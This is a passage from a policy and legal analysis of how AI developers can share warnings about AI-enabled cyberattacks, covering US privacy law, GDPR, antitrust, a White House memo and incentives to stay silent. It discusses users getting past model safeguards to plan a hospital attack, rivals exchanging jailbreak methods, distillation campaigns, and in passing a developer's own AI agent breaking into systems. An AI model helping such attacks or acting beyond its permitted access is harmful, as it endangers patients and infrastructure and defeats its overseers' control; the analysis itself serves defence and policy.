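Companies also worry that what they tell one agency will reach another. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, said in September 2026 that some companies hesitate to call because they think the bureau passes information to regulators for regulatory purposes, which he said is "not the case". Starks (2026), in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, adds that the bureau has held meetings for companies' outside lawyers to explain what it offers victims. These lawyers often decide whether a company contacts the FBI. Even without information from the FBI, a regulator can demand the same facts directly from the company. The 2015 Act stops regulators from using a shared indicator to punish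 lawful activity, but it doesn't stop them from investigating the incident by other means.

Withholding information about an incident also carries legal risks. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, concealed a 2016 breach while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier one. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

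A publicly traded developer may be misleading its shareholders if it calls a risk hypothetical in its filings while privately warning customers that it has happened. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The complaint included a message in which an employee admitted lying to an outside security firm that had asked about similar attacks. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, so the precedent is better for companies than the original lawsuit suggested. The case still gives lawyers a reason to check a warning against the company's public statements before the company sends it.

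### Contracts and export controls

A contract with a business customer may require the developer to keep the customer's data confidential, and the 2015 Act does not override contracts. Some customers also pay for the developer to keep no logs of their use, which leaves the developer with little to share.

A court order can override a company's contractual commitments, as the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, but had to comply while the order stood. A developer that sends a voluntary warning has no such order to override its contracts, even if its intentions are good. It needs a contract clause that permits disclosure for security reasons, and has to negotiate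 it before the incident.

Export controls can apply to the technical detail in a warning, especially an explanation of how to build software that breaks into computers. US rules can require a licence to send such information abroad or to share it with some foreign nationals inside the United States. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed rules so broad that Google warned it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to continue its ordinary security work. The department withdrew the proposal. Its later rules exclude vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, meaning exchanges with the people responsible for fixing the problem.

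Telling a foreign hospital how an intruder got in should be safe under export controls, but sending a foreign research group a working attack that a model wrote during testing may not be if the group has no role in the repair. Most warnings need no export licence, but someone has to check, and few incident teams include an export lawyer.

### What a developer may do with conversations

The most important legal limit on sharing information during AI incidents is probably the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for email and rented computing. It governs what a provider that serves the public may reveal about its users. Users can sue a provider that knowingly violates the Act.

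Under *18 USC 2702* (OpenJurist), a provider must not knowingly disclose the stored contents of a message to "any person or entity" unless an exception applies. For records about the customer, such as a name, payment method or network address, the law restricts only disclosure to government. A developer can therefore give an attacker's network address to a private hospital without breaking this law, but needs an exception to give it to CISA or to a county hospital, which also counts as government.

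While the 2015 Act is in force, it removes much of this difficulty by letting a company share an indicator even if another law would forbid it. This covers an indicator taken from a conversation, such as a flaw the user described, but not the whole conversation.

For everything else, the developer has to find an exception:

- **Emergency.** A provider may give a government body contents or records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The material must relate to the emergency. Until 2002, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2010), the provider had to believe "reasonably" that the danger was "immediate". The current test is easier to meet.
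- **Protecting the provider.** A provider may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, lists this among the exceptions that may support threat sharing. It fits an attack on the developer better than an attack on a hospital.
- **Consent.** Developers' terms often state that the company may report dangerous use. Lawyers can dispute whether clicking "accept" amounts to consent for a particular disclosure.
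- **Evidence of a crime.** A provider may give police contents that seem to concern a crime, but only if it came across them inadvertently. A developer that scans conversations for misuse would struggle to argue that it found one by accident.

None of this applies to a developer's logs of its own test agents, because no customer wrote them. The Stored Communications Act would not have stopped OpenAI from telling an American hospital everything about an incident like the one at Services Australia.

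#### Whether the law covers chatbots at all

The 1986 Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot processes what people type, so it looks like a remote computing service. It is harder to call it an electronic communication service, since no other person receives the messages.

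Some practitioners already assume that the Act applies. Stanford CIS (2026) examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security investigator cited the Act's rules to obtain ChatGPT data, and inferred that the investigator saw OpenAI as a covered provider. It also found the affidavit "kind of cagey", so the document only hints at the government's position, and it is not a ruling. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fit both categories. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, argues that the Act probably bars civil litigants from subpoenaing the contents of chats from companies such as OpenAI.

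The best argument against coverage is that the remote computing rule protects contents that a provider holds solely to store or process them for the customer, while many developers also read conversations to look for misuse, and some train models on them. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to find that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used people's messages for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. A critique in Lawfare argues that California's approach guts the law's protections.

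The same definitions also affect foreign intelligence surveillance and international access to data, according to Pervaiz (2026), so courts may hesitate to exclude chatbots just to make warnings easier. Until a higher court decides whether the Act applies, a careful developer will comply with it, because wrongly ignoring it could lead to a class action, while complying unnecessarily would only mean waiting for a few warrants.

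State privacy laws can also restrict sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 22 states with broad privacy statutes, which can treat even a network address as personal data. Most of these statutes let companies disclose data to prevent or investigate attacks. The firm notes that California's exemption for fighting fraud and other illegal activity is narrower, covering only disclosures to law enforcement. A company could therefore have a weaker legal basis for sharing such data with a hospital than with the police, although the hospital is the one that can fix the vulnerability.

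#### The European rule

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, whether in the contents of communications or in records about them. Personal data can include a network address, and a company needs a lawful basis to share any of it. One basis is a "legitimate interest" that the individual's rights do not outweigh. The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, recognise network security as such an interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. They also recognise reporting possible crimes to the authorities as a legitimate interest.

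A European developer would therefore ask much the same questions about a hospital, an ISAC and the police, namely whether the recipient needs a given detail and whether less would do. This test is more flexible than the American law and allows warnings about stolen billing data as well as about danger to life. It is also less predictable, because the developer has to weigh the interests itself within hours, and a regulator may disagree a year later. Sending the data to an American agency is also subject to rules on transfers outside the EU.

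### The first 72 hours of a hospital case

Suppose an American developer's monitoring system flags an account at 6 p.m. on a Friday, while the 2015 Act is in force. Over two days, the user has asked the model for help getting into a private hospital's remote-access server, pasted in 12 patient records as proof of success, and written that he will encrypt the intensive care unit's systems on Sunday night.

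On Friday night, the developer saves the logs and telephones the hospital. It can describe the flaw in the server, the attacker's network addresses, the type of records taken and the planned time. The first three are plainly indicators, and the time is probably one too because it is an attribute of the threat. The developer should leave out the user's name because the hospital does not need it to disconnect the server.

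The developer also calls the FBI. Shutting down intensive care could kill people, so the emergency exception applies. The developer can hand over the messages about the plan and the account holder's identity, but not the same user's unrelated chats about his divorce. If the FBI wants those, it can ask the developer to preserve them and then get a warrant. The developer and the FBI should also agree on when to suspend the account. Suspending it immediately cuts off the model's help but alerts the attacker that someone has noticed.

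On Saturday, the developer removes the patients' names and sends the indicators to CISA by email or web form. It sends the health sector's ISAC details of the flaw, the addresses and any malicious files, but not the hospital's name. Other hospitals with the same server can then check their logs before Sunday night.

On Sunday and Monday, the developer looks for related accounts and updates everyone. By now its lawyers are dealing with customer contracts, possible reporting duties and, if it is publicly traded, whether it needs to tell investors.

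| Recipient | What the developer can send at once | What counsel would probably delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The flaw, addresses, planned time and type of data taken | The full conversation, the user's name, and why the safeguards failed |
| Health sector's ISAC | The flaw, addresses and malicious files | The hospital's name, until the hospital agrees |
| CISA | The same indicators, through the DHS process | An analysis of the model's safeguards |
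| FBI | Messages about the plan and the user's identity | Unrelated conversations, until a warrant arrives |

Most of what lawyers would delay is of little use to the hospital on Friday night, but an explanation of why the safeguards failed could help other developers stop the attacker from moving to their models. That explanation is also the document a plaintiff would most want. A developer could send rivals only the prompts that got past the safeguards, without names or any discussion of fault, but a company in the middle of an emergency may not think to separate the prompts from the rest.

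Small changes to the facts would change what the developer could share. If the user planned only to steal billing records, the danger to life would be hard to show, and the FBI would probably have to wait for a warrant to see the messages. If the 2015 Act had lapsed, the developer could still give a private hospital the attacker's addresses. Unless another exception applied, it would be harder to lawfully describe the flaw, which the developer learned from the contents of a conversation. The developer could tell CISA about both under the emergency exception, so it could share the details more easily with the federal government than with the hospital.

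Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advises companies to document their reasons for sharing. In the hospital case, a two-line note written on Friday night to record why staff feared for patients' lives would be good evidence of good faith. A company can also have its lawyers approve a template for the first phone call months in advance, which would remove the most dangerous delay.

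### The civil-liberties objection

Congress could widen the safe harbour to let developers share anything relevant to a serious AI threat. Civil-liberties groups opposed even the narrower 2015 Act while Congress was debating it, and Senator Ron Wyden called it "a surveillance bill by another name". They argued that vague definitions and legal immunity would encourage companies to give the government personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to get.

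The objection is stronger for chatbots than it was for network addresses, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, but it generally does not stop a company from choosing to search its own records and volunteer what it finds. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act partly to fill gaps like this. According to Lawfare, legislators feared the "gradual erosion" of privacy and worried that uncertainty would discourage people from using new technology. A safe harbour for "concerning" conversations could also lead companies to over-report, since they would lose nothing by doing so and might face serious consequences if they reported too little.

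Supporters of wider protection reply that the 2015 Act already has privacy safeguards, and that the inspectors general found no known harm under it. Their finding is reassuring about the present system but weak evidence that a wider one would be safe, because they mostly reviewed technical data about attacks rather than private conversations.

A safe harbour is easier to justify for information that involves no customer, such as the logs of a developer's own agents or tests of a model's hacking ability. It would barely reduce users' privacy and would cover several of the gaps in the 2015 Act. Conversations could stay under the existing rules, and police can already get chatbot evidence by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which officers found incriminating ChatGPT conversations on a suspect's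 phone after he agreed to let them search it.

If Congress widens the emergency exception, existing law offers a model for oversight. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2702* requires a count of the accounts from which the Justice Department receives voluntary emergency disclosures, and a summary of the basis for disclosure in cases where the department closed the investigation without charges. Collecting the same information on disclosures by AI developers would help reveal over-reporting.

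### The December 2026 memorandum

On 7 December 2026, four days before the 2015 Act was due to expire, the White House issued a memorandum meant to reduce companies' fears without waiting for Congress. It orders regulatory agencies to immediately review their "existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting. According to Geller, the agencies must then take any lawful and necessary steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" with government and within industry.

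*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes Trump's document as a safe-harbour memo under which agencies should propose ways to ease liability. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report. The agencies' work is to run for 12 months and covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the memo "an unequivocal message" to the owners of critical infrastructure (*White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*, The News International, 2026).

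The quoted order directs agencies to find protections but does not itself protect companies. A developer that discovered an attack on 8 December would have had no new protection until an agency acted.

Agencies can reduce some of the legal risks of reporting. A regulator can promise not to open a case on the basis of a voluntary report, or to reduce a penalty. It can also give a written assurance of privacy, which strengthens a claim to withhold records. The Justice Department could announce that it will not normally prosecute a developer that promptly reports a break-in by its own AI agent. That would address developers' fear of prosecution, which the Australian inquiry into OpenAI may have made worse.

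But an agency cannot waive rights that belong to someone else. Victims could still sue a developer over the break-in, and shareholders could still sue over a misleading filing. Users would keep their rights under the Stored Communications Act, and customer contracts would not change. State attorneys general and European regulators could still act. An agency also cannot create a new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. LexBlog noted of an earlier executive order on cybersecurity that the executive branch had no power to exempt shared information from that law or to indemnify companies that met security standards.

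Barack Obama faced this limit in 2015. The Washington Post reported that he signed an order encouraging centres where companies and government could share data, but had asked Congress the month before for a law to shield companies from lawsuits. That request eventually led to the 2015 Act. The 2026 memorandum can make agencies more receptive to a company that contacts them, but the company's lawyers will still worry about lawsuits from people the agencies do not control.

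## Antitrust law and commercial reasons to withhold

A developer that warns a hospital or CISA about an attack has little to fear from antitrust law, which mainly concerns agreements between competitors. The law matters more when one developer wants to tell another about a jailbreak, a suspicious customer or an alarming test result, and developers often cite it as a reason for not sharing more with each other. But a company may also stay silent because the information would help a rival or embarrass the company itself, and changing antitrust law would not remove those motives.

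### How the Sherman Act treats an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Anyone suing under it must show an agreement between separate companies. Anthropic restricted supply when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but this did not break section 1 because Anthropic made the decision without any agreement with a competitor.

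A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing competition with and without the agreement.

Exchanging information can be evidence of a secret price-fixing deal, but it can also be unlawful in itself. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), a federal appeals court let a case proceed against oil companies that had exchanged detailed salary data, although the plaintiff did not allege that they had agreed on what to pay. Courts apply the rule of reason to such cases, and the result depends heavily on what the companies exchanged. Current and future prices, costs, output and business plans are the most sensitive, because rivals who know each other's plans can more easily stop competing.

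Losing is expensive. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials see no problem.

#### The 2014 statement

By 2014, lawyers had advised some companies that sharing threat information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal antitrust law, tried to reassure these companies with a joint *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies wrote that they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that companies nearly always share such information to protect networks, and that it is usually very technical, such as the digital fingerprint of a virus, which does not help anyone raise prices.

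They relied on a letter the Justice Department sent in October 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange good practices and vulnerabilities, and perhaps eventually details of live attacks. The department said it did not intend to sue as long as participants discussed only security issues, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation. An AI developer may find it much harder than a power company to avoid discussing future products, because the dangerous ability it wants to warn about may be a feature of its next model.

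#### The exemption in the 2015 Act

Congress went further with the 2015 Act. Under the U.S. Code, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers assistance, so one developer could send engineers to help another during a break-in.

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* limits the exemption. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The exemption expires with the rest of the Act on 11 December unless Congress renews it. The 2014 statement has no expiry date, but it describes only how two agencies expect to enforce the law.

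More general guidance has been missing since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, asked the agencies to start by restoring a 1996 "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs that are run by a third party and use data more than three months old. That zone would be a poor model for live warnings, which are worth little after three months.

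### Four exchanges, from safe to risky

The table places four things that rival developers might do on a scale of antitrust risk.

| Exchange | What is commercially sensitive | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators | Almost nothing | Very low, and the 2015 Act exempts it |
| Jailbreak methods | Little, if the companies discuss only the method | Low, even where the Act does not clearly apply |
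| Test results for an unreleased model | Possibly a rival's product plans | Moderate, depending on the detail |
| An agreement to delay a release | The agreement itself limits supply | High, and possibly illegal per se |

In 2014 the agencies had attack indicators in mind, but to catch someone copying several models at once through distillation, developers would want to compare account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and scrambled versions of prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). A list of suspicious accounts is also a partial list of customers, and a joint decision to cut them off could look like a boycott. The 2015 Act's exemption covers neither customer lists nor boycotts. Developers would face less legal risk if they shared only technical signs of copying and each decided alone whom to ban.

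Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreak methods, which resemble the vulnerabilities that the energy companies wanted to exchange in 2000. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. Restrictions like these reduce antitrust risk because they should keep the information away from the people who set prices and plan products.

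**Test results for an unreleased model** are harder to judge. A developer might find that its next model can help design a dangerous pathogen. Telling rivals would let them check their own models for the same ability, but it would also reveal that a powerful new model is coming, and perhaps when. The developer could reduce the risk by describing the hazard and the test but leaving out the model's general scores and release date. It could also tell CAISI, which could warn the others without naming the company.

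OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests the companies may have feared that including unreleased models would draw regulatory scrutiny. That is possible, but companies also have a commercial reason not to show a competitor their next product.

An agreement to delay a release is, in form, an agreement to limit output, and the Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) identifies National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) as the precedent that should worry developers most. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defence as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic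 AI risks differently, but a company would find out only after years of litigation.

Felstead describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides on its own to pause, but much higher if the companies formally agree to do so. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that would make companies keep their promises, such as verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

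Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos, has drawn similar criticism. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that some antitrust experts think the coalition "risks violating Section 1". The objection looks weak if each partner uses the model only to repair its own software. It would be stronger if the partners had agreed among themselves to keep the model from their competitors, but there is no public evidence of that.

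### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026).

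The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for an exemption.

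The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), a complaint has had to allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough. Four executives endorsing an idea on the same day could be making a deal in public or just giving their opinions. Huamani does not mention an agreed date, amount of slowing or method of checking.

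Even a victory for the plaintiffs would not make it illegal to exchange attack indicators, because the case is about slowing development. But the lawsuit may still discourage these exchanges, because plaintiffs can demand relevant documents, which might include messages between the four companies' safety teams. A lawyer who once approved informal calls about jailbreaks now has to consider how a plaintiff would present notes from those calls.

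Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, writing that the government would not need to join discussions between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new law before starting work. Both could be right, because companies can already do much safety work separately and exchange technical warnings, but a binding agreement on the pace of development would be legally dangerous.

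Politicians and officials have been hostile to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators, much broader than Amodei's, for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means keeping competitors out. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

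Antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were less dismissive of the underlying problem. The Chamber asked them whether agreements to slow or coordinate releases for safety needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Professional Engineers case to argue that agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many answered. It asked about slowing or coordinating releases rather than sharing warnings, so the answers reveal little about sharing jailbreaks or indicators.

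### The argument for a waiver

Just Security published the fullest case for a new law. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill to create an exemption. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI dangers are too large for one developer to handle, so rivals must exchange information or act together.
2. Antitrust law forbids part of what they need to do and leaves much of the rest uncertain.
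3. This legal risk is a central reason why they hold back.
4. Guidance from the agencies would not remove the risk.
5. Congress can write an exemption that is narrow enough to prevent abuse.

Distillation is an example of a danger that no developer can handle alone. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, and someone banned for copying one company's model can move to another company's service.

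Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to developers agreeing on a delay, but a small one to sharing a jailbreak. The 2015 Act covers a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI, so the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, is too sweeping when it claims that current law permits the sharing of cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, according to a summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

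The best evidence that legal fear changes behaviour is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security quotes him as saying that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. He speaks for an industry body, but his account is credible because all the members would gain from stopping people who copy their models, so commercial self-interest does not easily explain their silence.

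Antitrust law could explain why AI developers stay silent on some matters, but Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. In a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The word "excuse" suggests that Gandhi does not think the law is the whole reason for their silence.

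Agency guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and the Justice Department often takes months to review a proposal. The 2014 statement left enough doubt that Congress still passed an exemption the next year. But slow review is mainly a problem for a company with an urgent question, and the Forum could ask for a letter covering its standing arrangements before an emergency, as the energy companies did. In his written testimony, Meserole asked Congress for "clear guidance" rather than an exemption, although the Forum has a policy against lobbying for specific measures.

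#### Whether the bill is narrow enough

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance in good faith about risks that include distillation by hostile states, help with weapons, serious disruption of infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice explaining the risk and the restriction. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026.

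The bill has several safeguards. An action's exclusive purpose must be to address a covered risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another aim. Companies that receive information must have internal controls on how they use it. The attorney general could ask a court to block an arrangement that was likely to increase AI risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

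The bill is wider than the 2015 Act in one respect. Both exclude price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of prices or costs, but the bill drops the Act's exclusion of customer lists and future competitive planning. Developers could therefore compare suspicious accounts and discuss unreleased models more freely. That would help with warnings about distillation and model capabilities, but it would also give rivals information that they could misuse.

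The bill's protection is also weaker than that of the 2015 Act, under which exchanging indicators does not count as an antitrust violation. The bill only creates an affirmative defence, so the company has to prove it met the conditions. It could win and still have to pay for lengthy litigation, which is one reason its lawyers are cautious.

Congress could exempt information sharing from antitrust law without also exempting agreements to delay products. Companies that share a warning remain free to compete, but a joint delay deprives customers of a product and could protect the market leaders, even if they sincerely believe the product is dangerous. The narrower exemption would meet much of the need in an AI incident and provoke less opposition. The idea has had some support in Congress: *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had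 at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

### When silence pays

Even with a perfect antitrust exemption, companies would need a reason to share. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that spend money on security and can learn from each other's work. In their model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at lower cost. But each firm does best by using the other's information and giving nothing back, so firms won't keep sharing unless something rewards them for honouring the agreement. Firms that share also spend less on their own security, so they may end up either more or less secure.

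In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, developers A and B have each found a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Each company would gain $5 million from receiving the other's warning, because it could fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Sending a warning would cost $2 million in staff time, legal risk and help to a competitor.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
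| A shares | Each gains $3m | A loses $2m, B gains $5m |
| A stays silent | A gains $5m, B loses $2m | Neither gains anything |

If B shares, A gains $5 million by staying silent but only $3 million by sharing. If B stays silent, A gains nothing by staying silent but loses $2 million by sharing. A is therefore $2 million better off staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained $3 million if both had shared.

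If an antitrust exemption cut the cost of sending a warning to $500,000, the sender would still be $500,000 better off staying silent. In a single exchange, legal protection can reduce the cost of sharing, but sharing is profitable only if the sender gets something in return.

#### Reciprocity and membership rules

Companies that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to share. Suppose A and B find new jailbreaks every month, and each keeps sharing only as long as the other does. With the original cost of $2 million, a company gains $3 million each month that both share, but if it goes silent it gains $5 million once and nothing afterwards. If *p* is the probability that the exchange continues for another month, the total expected value of sharing is 3/(1 − *p*) million dollars, which is at least as good as going silent when *p* is 40 per cent or more.

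That threshold is the cost of sending a warning divided by the value of receiving one. If legal protection cuts the cost to $500,000, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. An exemption can therefore make reciprocity work in more cases, although it does not by itself create a reason to share.

Reciprocity also requires each company to notice when the other withholds information, which is difficult because a partner that sends nothing may have found nothing. If A and B notice only one in four cases of withholding, the threshold at the original cost rises from 40 per cent to about 73 per cent.

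A membership rule can make sharing the better choice even in a single exchange. If a sharing body fines members $3 million for withholding a warning, a silent company gains only $2 million when the other shares and loses $3 million when neither does, so sharing is $1 million better in both cases. But the body would have to prove that a member withheld a warning, perhaps by auditing its incident records, and few companies would welcome that. The Forum describes its agreement as voluntary.

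CISA has less scope to insist on reciprocity. The 2015 Act does not authorize federal agencies to share indicators only with companies that provide some in return, and sharing an indicator does not entitle a company to similar information. These rules protect companies from pressure to share, but they also let a company receive CISA's warnings for years without contributing any.

Reciprocity works badly when one partner has much less to share. If A finds four jailbreaks for every one that B finds, A spends $8 million sending warnings and gets $5 million back. A water utility has even less to offer, since it rarely knows anything that would help a developer protect its model. Warnings to defenders therefore depend mostly on goodwill, reputation or legal duties.

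Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic. They modelled two competing firms whose customers value security, and found that investing in security and sharing information reinforce each other. Sharing is more valuable in their model for larger firms and for those with similar products. The leading AI developers are large companies selling similar assistants, so sharing could still benefit them despite fierce competition. But both models are theoretical, and neither was designed for information that could reveal a competitor's next product.

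### Motives particular to AI

A developer that discloses an incident may damage its reputation and lose customers to rivals that kept similar incidents quiet. Anthropic's quick warnings about the spies who used Claude and OpenAI's slow warning about Medicare are consistent with this motive. But two cases are weak evidence, and OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all have listed shares, which gives them a reason to keep their most serious incidents quiet. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2003) found that American companies' share prices fell significantly on news that intruders had reached confidential data, but not after other breaches. A developer preparing to sell shares for the first time may be even more cautious, because bad news could lower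 the price or delay the sale. However, investors can sue a company that hides a serious problem, and no public evidence shows that a listing has delayed a particular AI warning.

There is strong evidence that developers worry about their models being copied through distillation. Just Security recounts that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published information in 2026 about large copying campaigns by Chinese companies. Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that members of both parties want such guidance. One sponsor stressed how expensive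 it is for American companies to stay ahead.

Fear of having a model copied can both encourage and discourage sharing. A developer wants to hear from rivals about accounts that are copying models, but may not want to publish long examples of its own model's output, because a copier could train on them. It may also limit outside access to a new model. Just Security argues that a wider release of Mythos would have made it easier to distil. This fear doesn't justify withholding an attacker's network address or the name of a vulnerable product, since neither helps anyone copy a model.

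Companies can also gain from publicising threats. A report that a model can break into almost anything makes the model look powerful to customers, and may persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Some outside researchers suspected that Anthropic's report on the Claude espionage campaign was partly an advertisement. Meserole, whose organisation represents the leading developers, acknowledged that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate".

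A warning can be true even if the company issuing it is suspected of seeking publicity. Anthropic's scan of open-source software, for example, found real and serious flaws. But a dramatic account of what a model did attracts more publicity than a list of addresses to block, so a company can publish a great deal about a threat without giving defenders much they can use.

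## Classified information

A company can usually decide whether to disclose information about an AI incident, but an official who passes on a classified report without permission may lose their job or go to prison. The NSA might know that a foreign group is attacking a waterworks and which AI model the group is using, but not be allowed to tell anyone at the waterworks.

### Clearances, originator control and tear lines

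Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the standards for classifying and declassifying national security information, as the Department of Justice explains in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act. The order has three levels, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure:

- **Confidential** information could cause damage to national security.
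- **Secret** information could cause serious damage.
- **Top Secret** information could cause exceptionally grave damage.

Many intercepts carry a further restriction. Only people admitted to a particular intelligence programme can read them, and only in a specially secured room.

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that specific information. A company also needs a facility clearance to keep classified documents on its premises, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for one. A small town's water utility almost certainly has no facility clearance, though a frontier developer with defence contracts may well have one.

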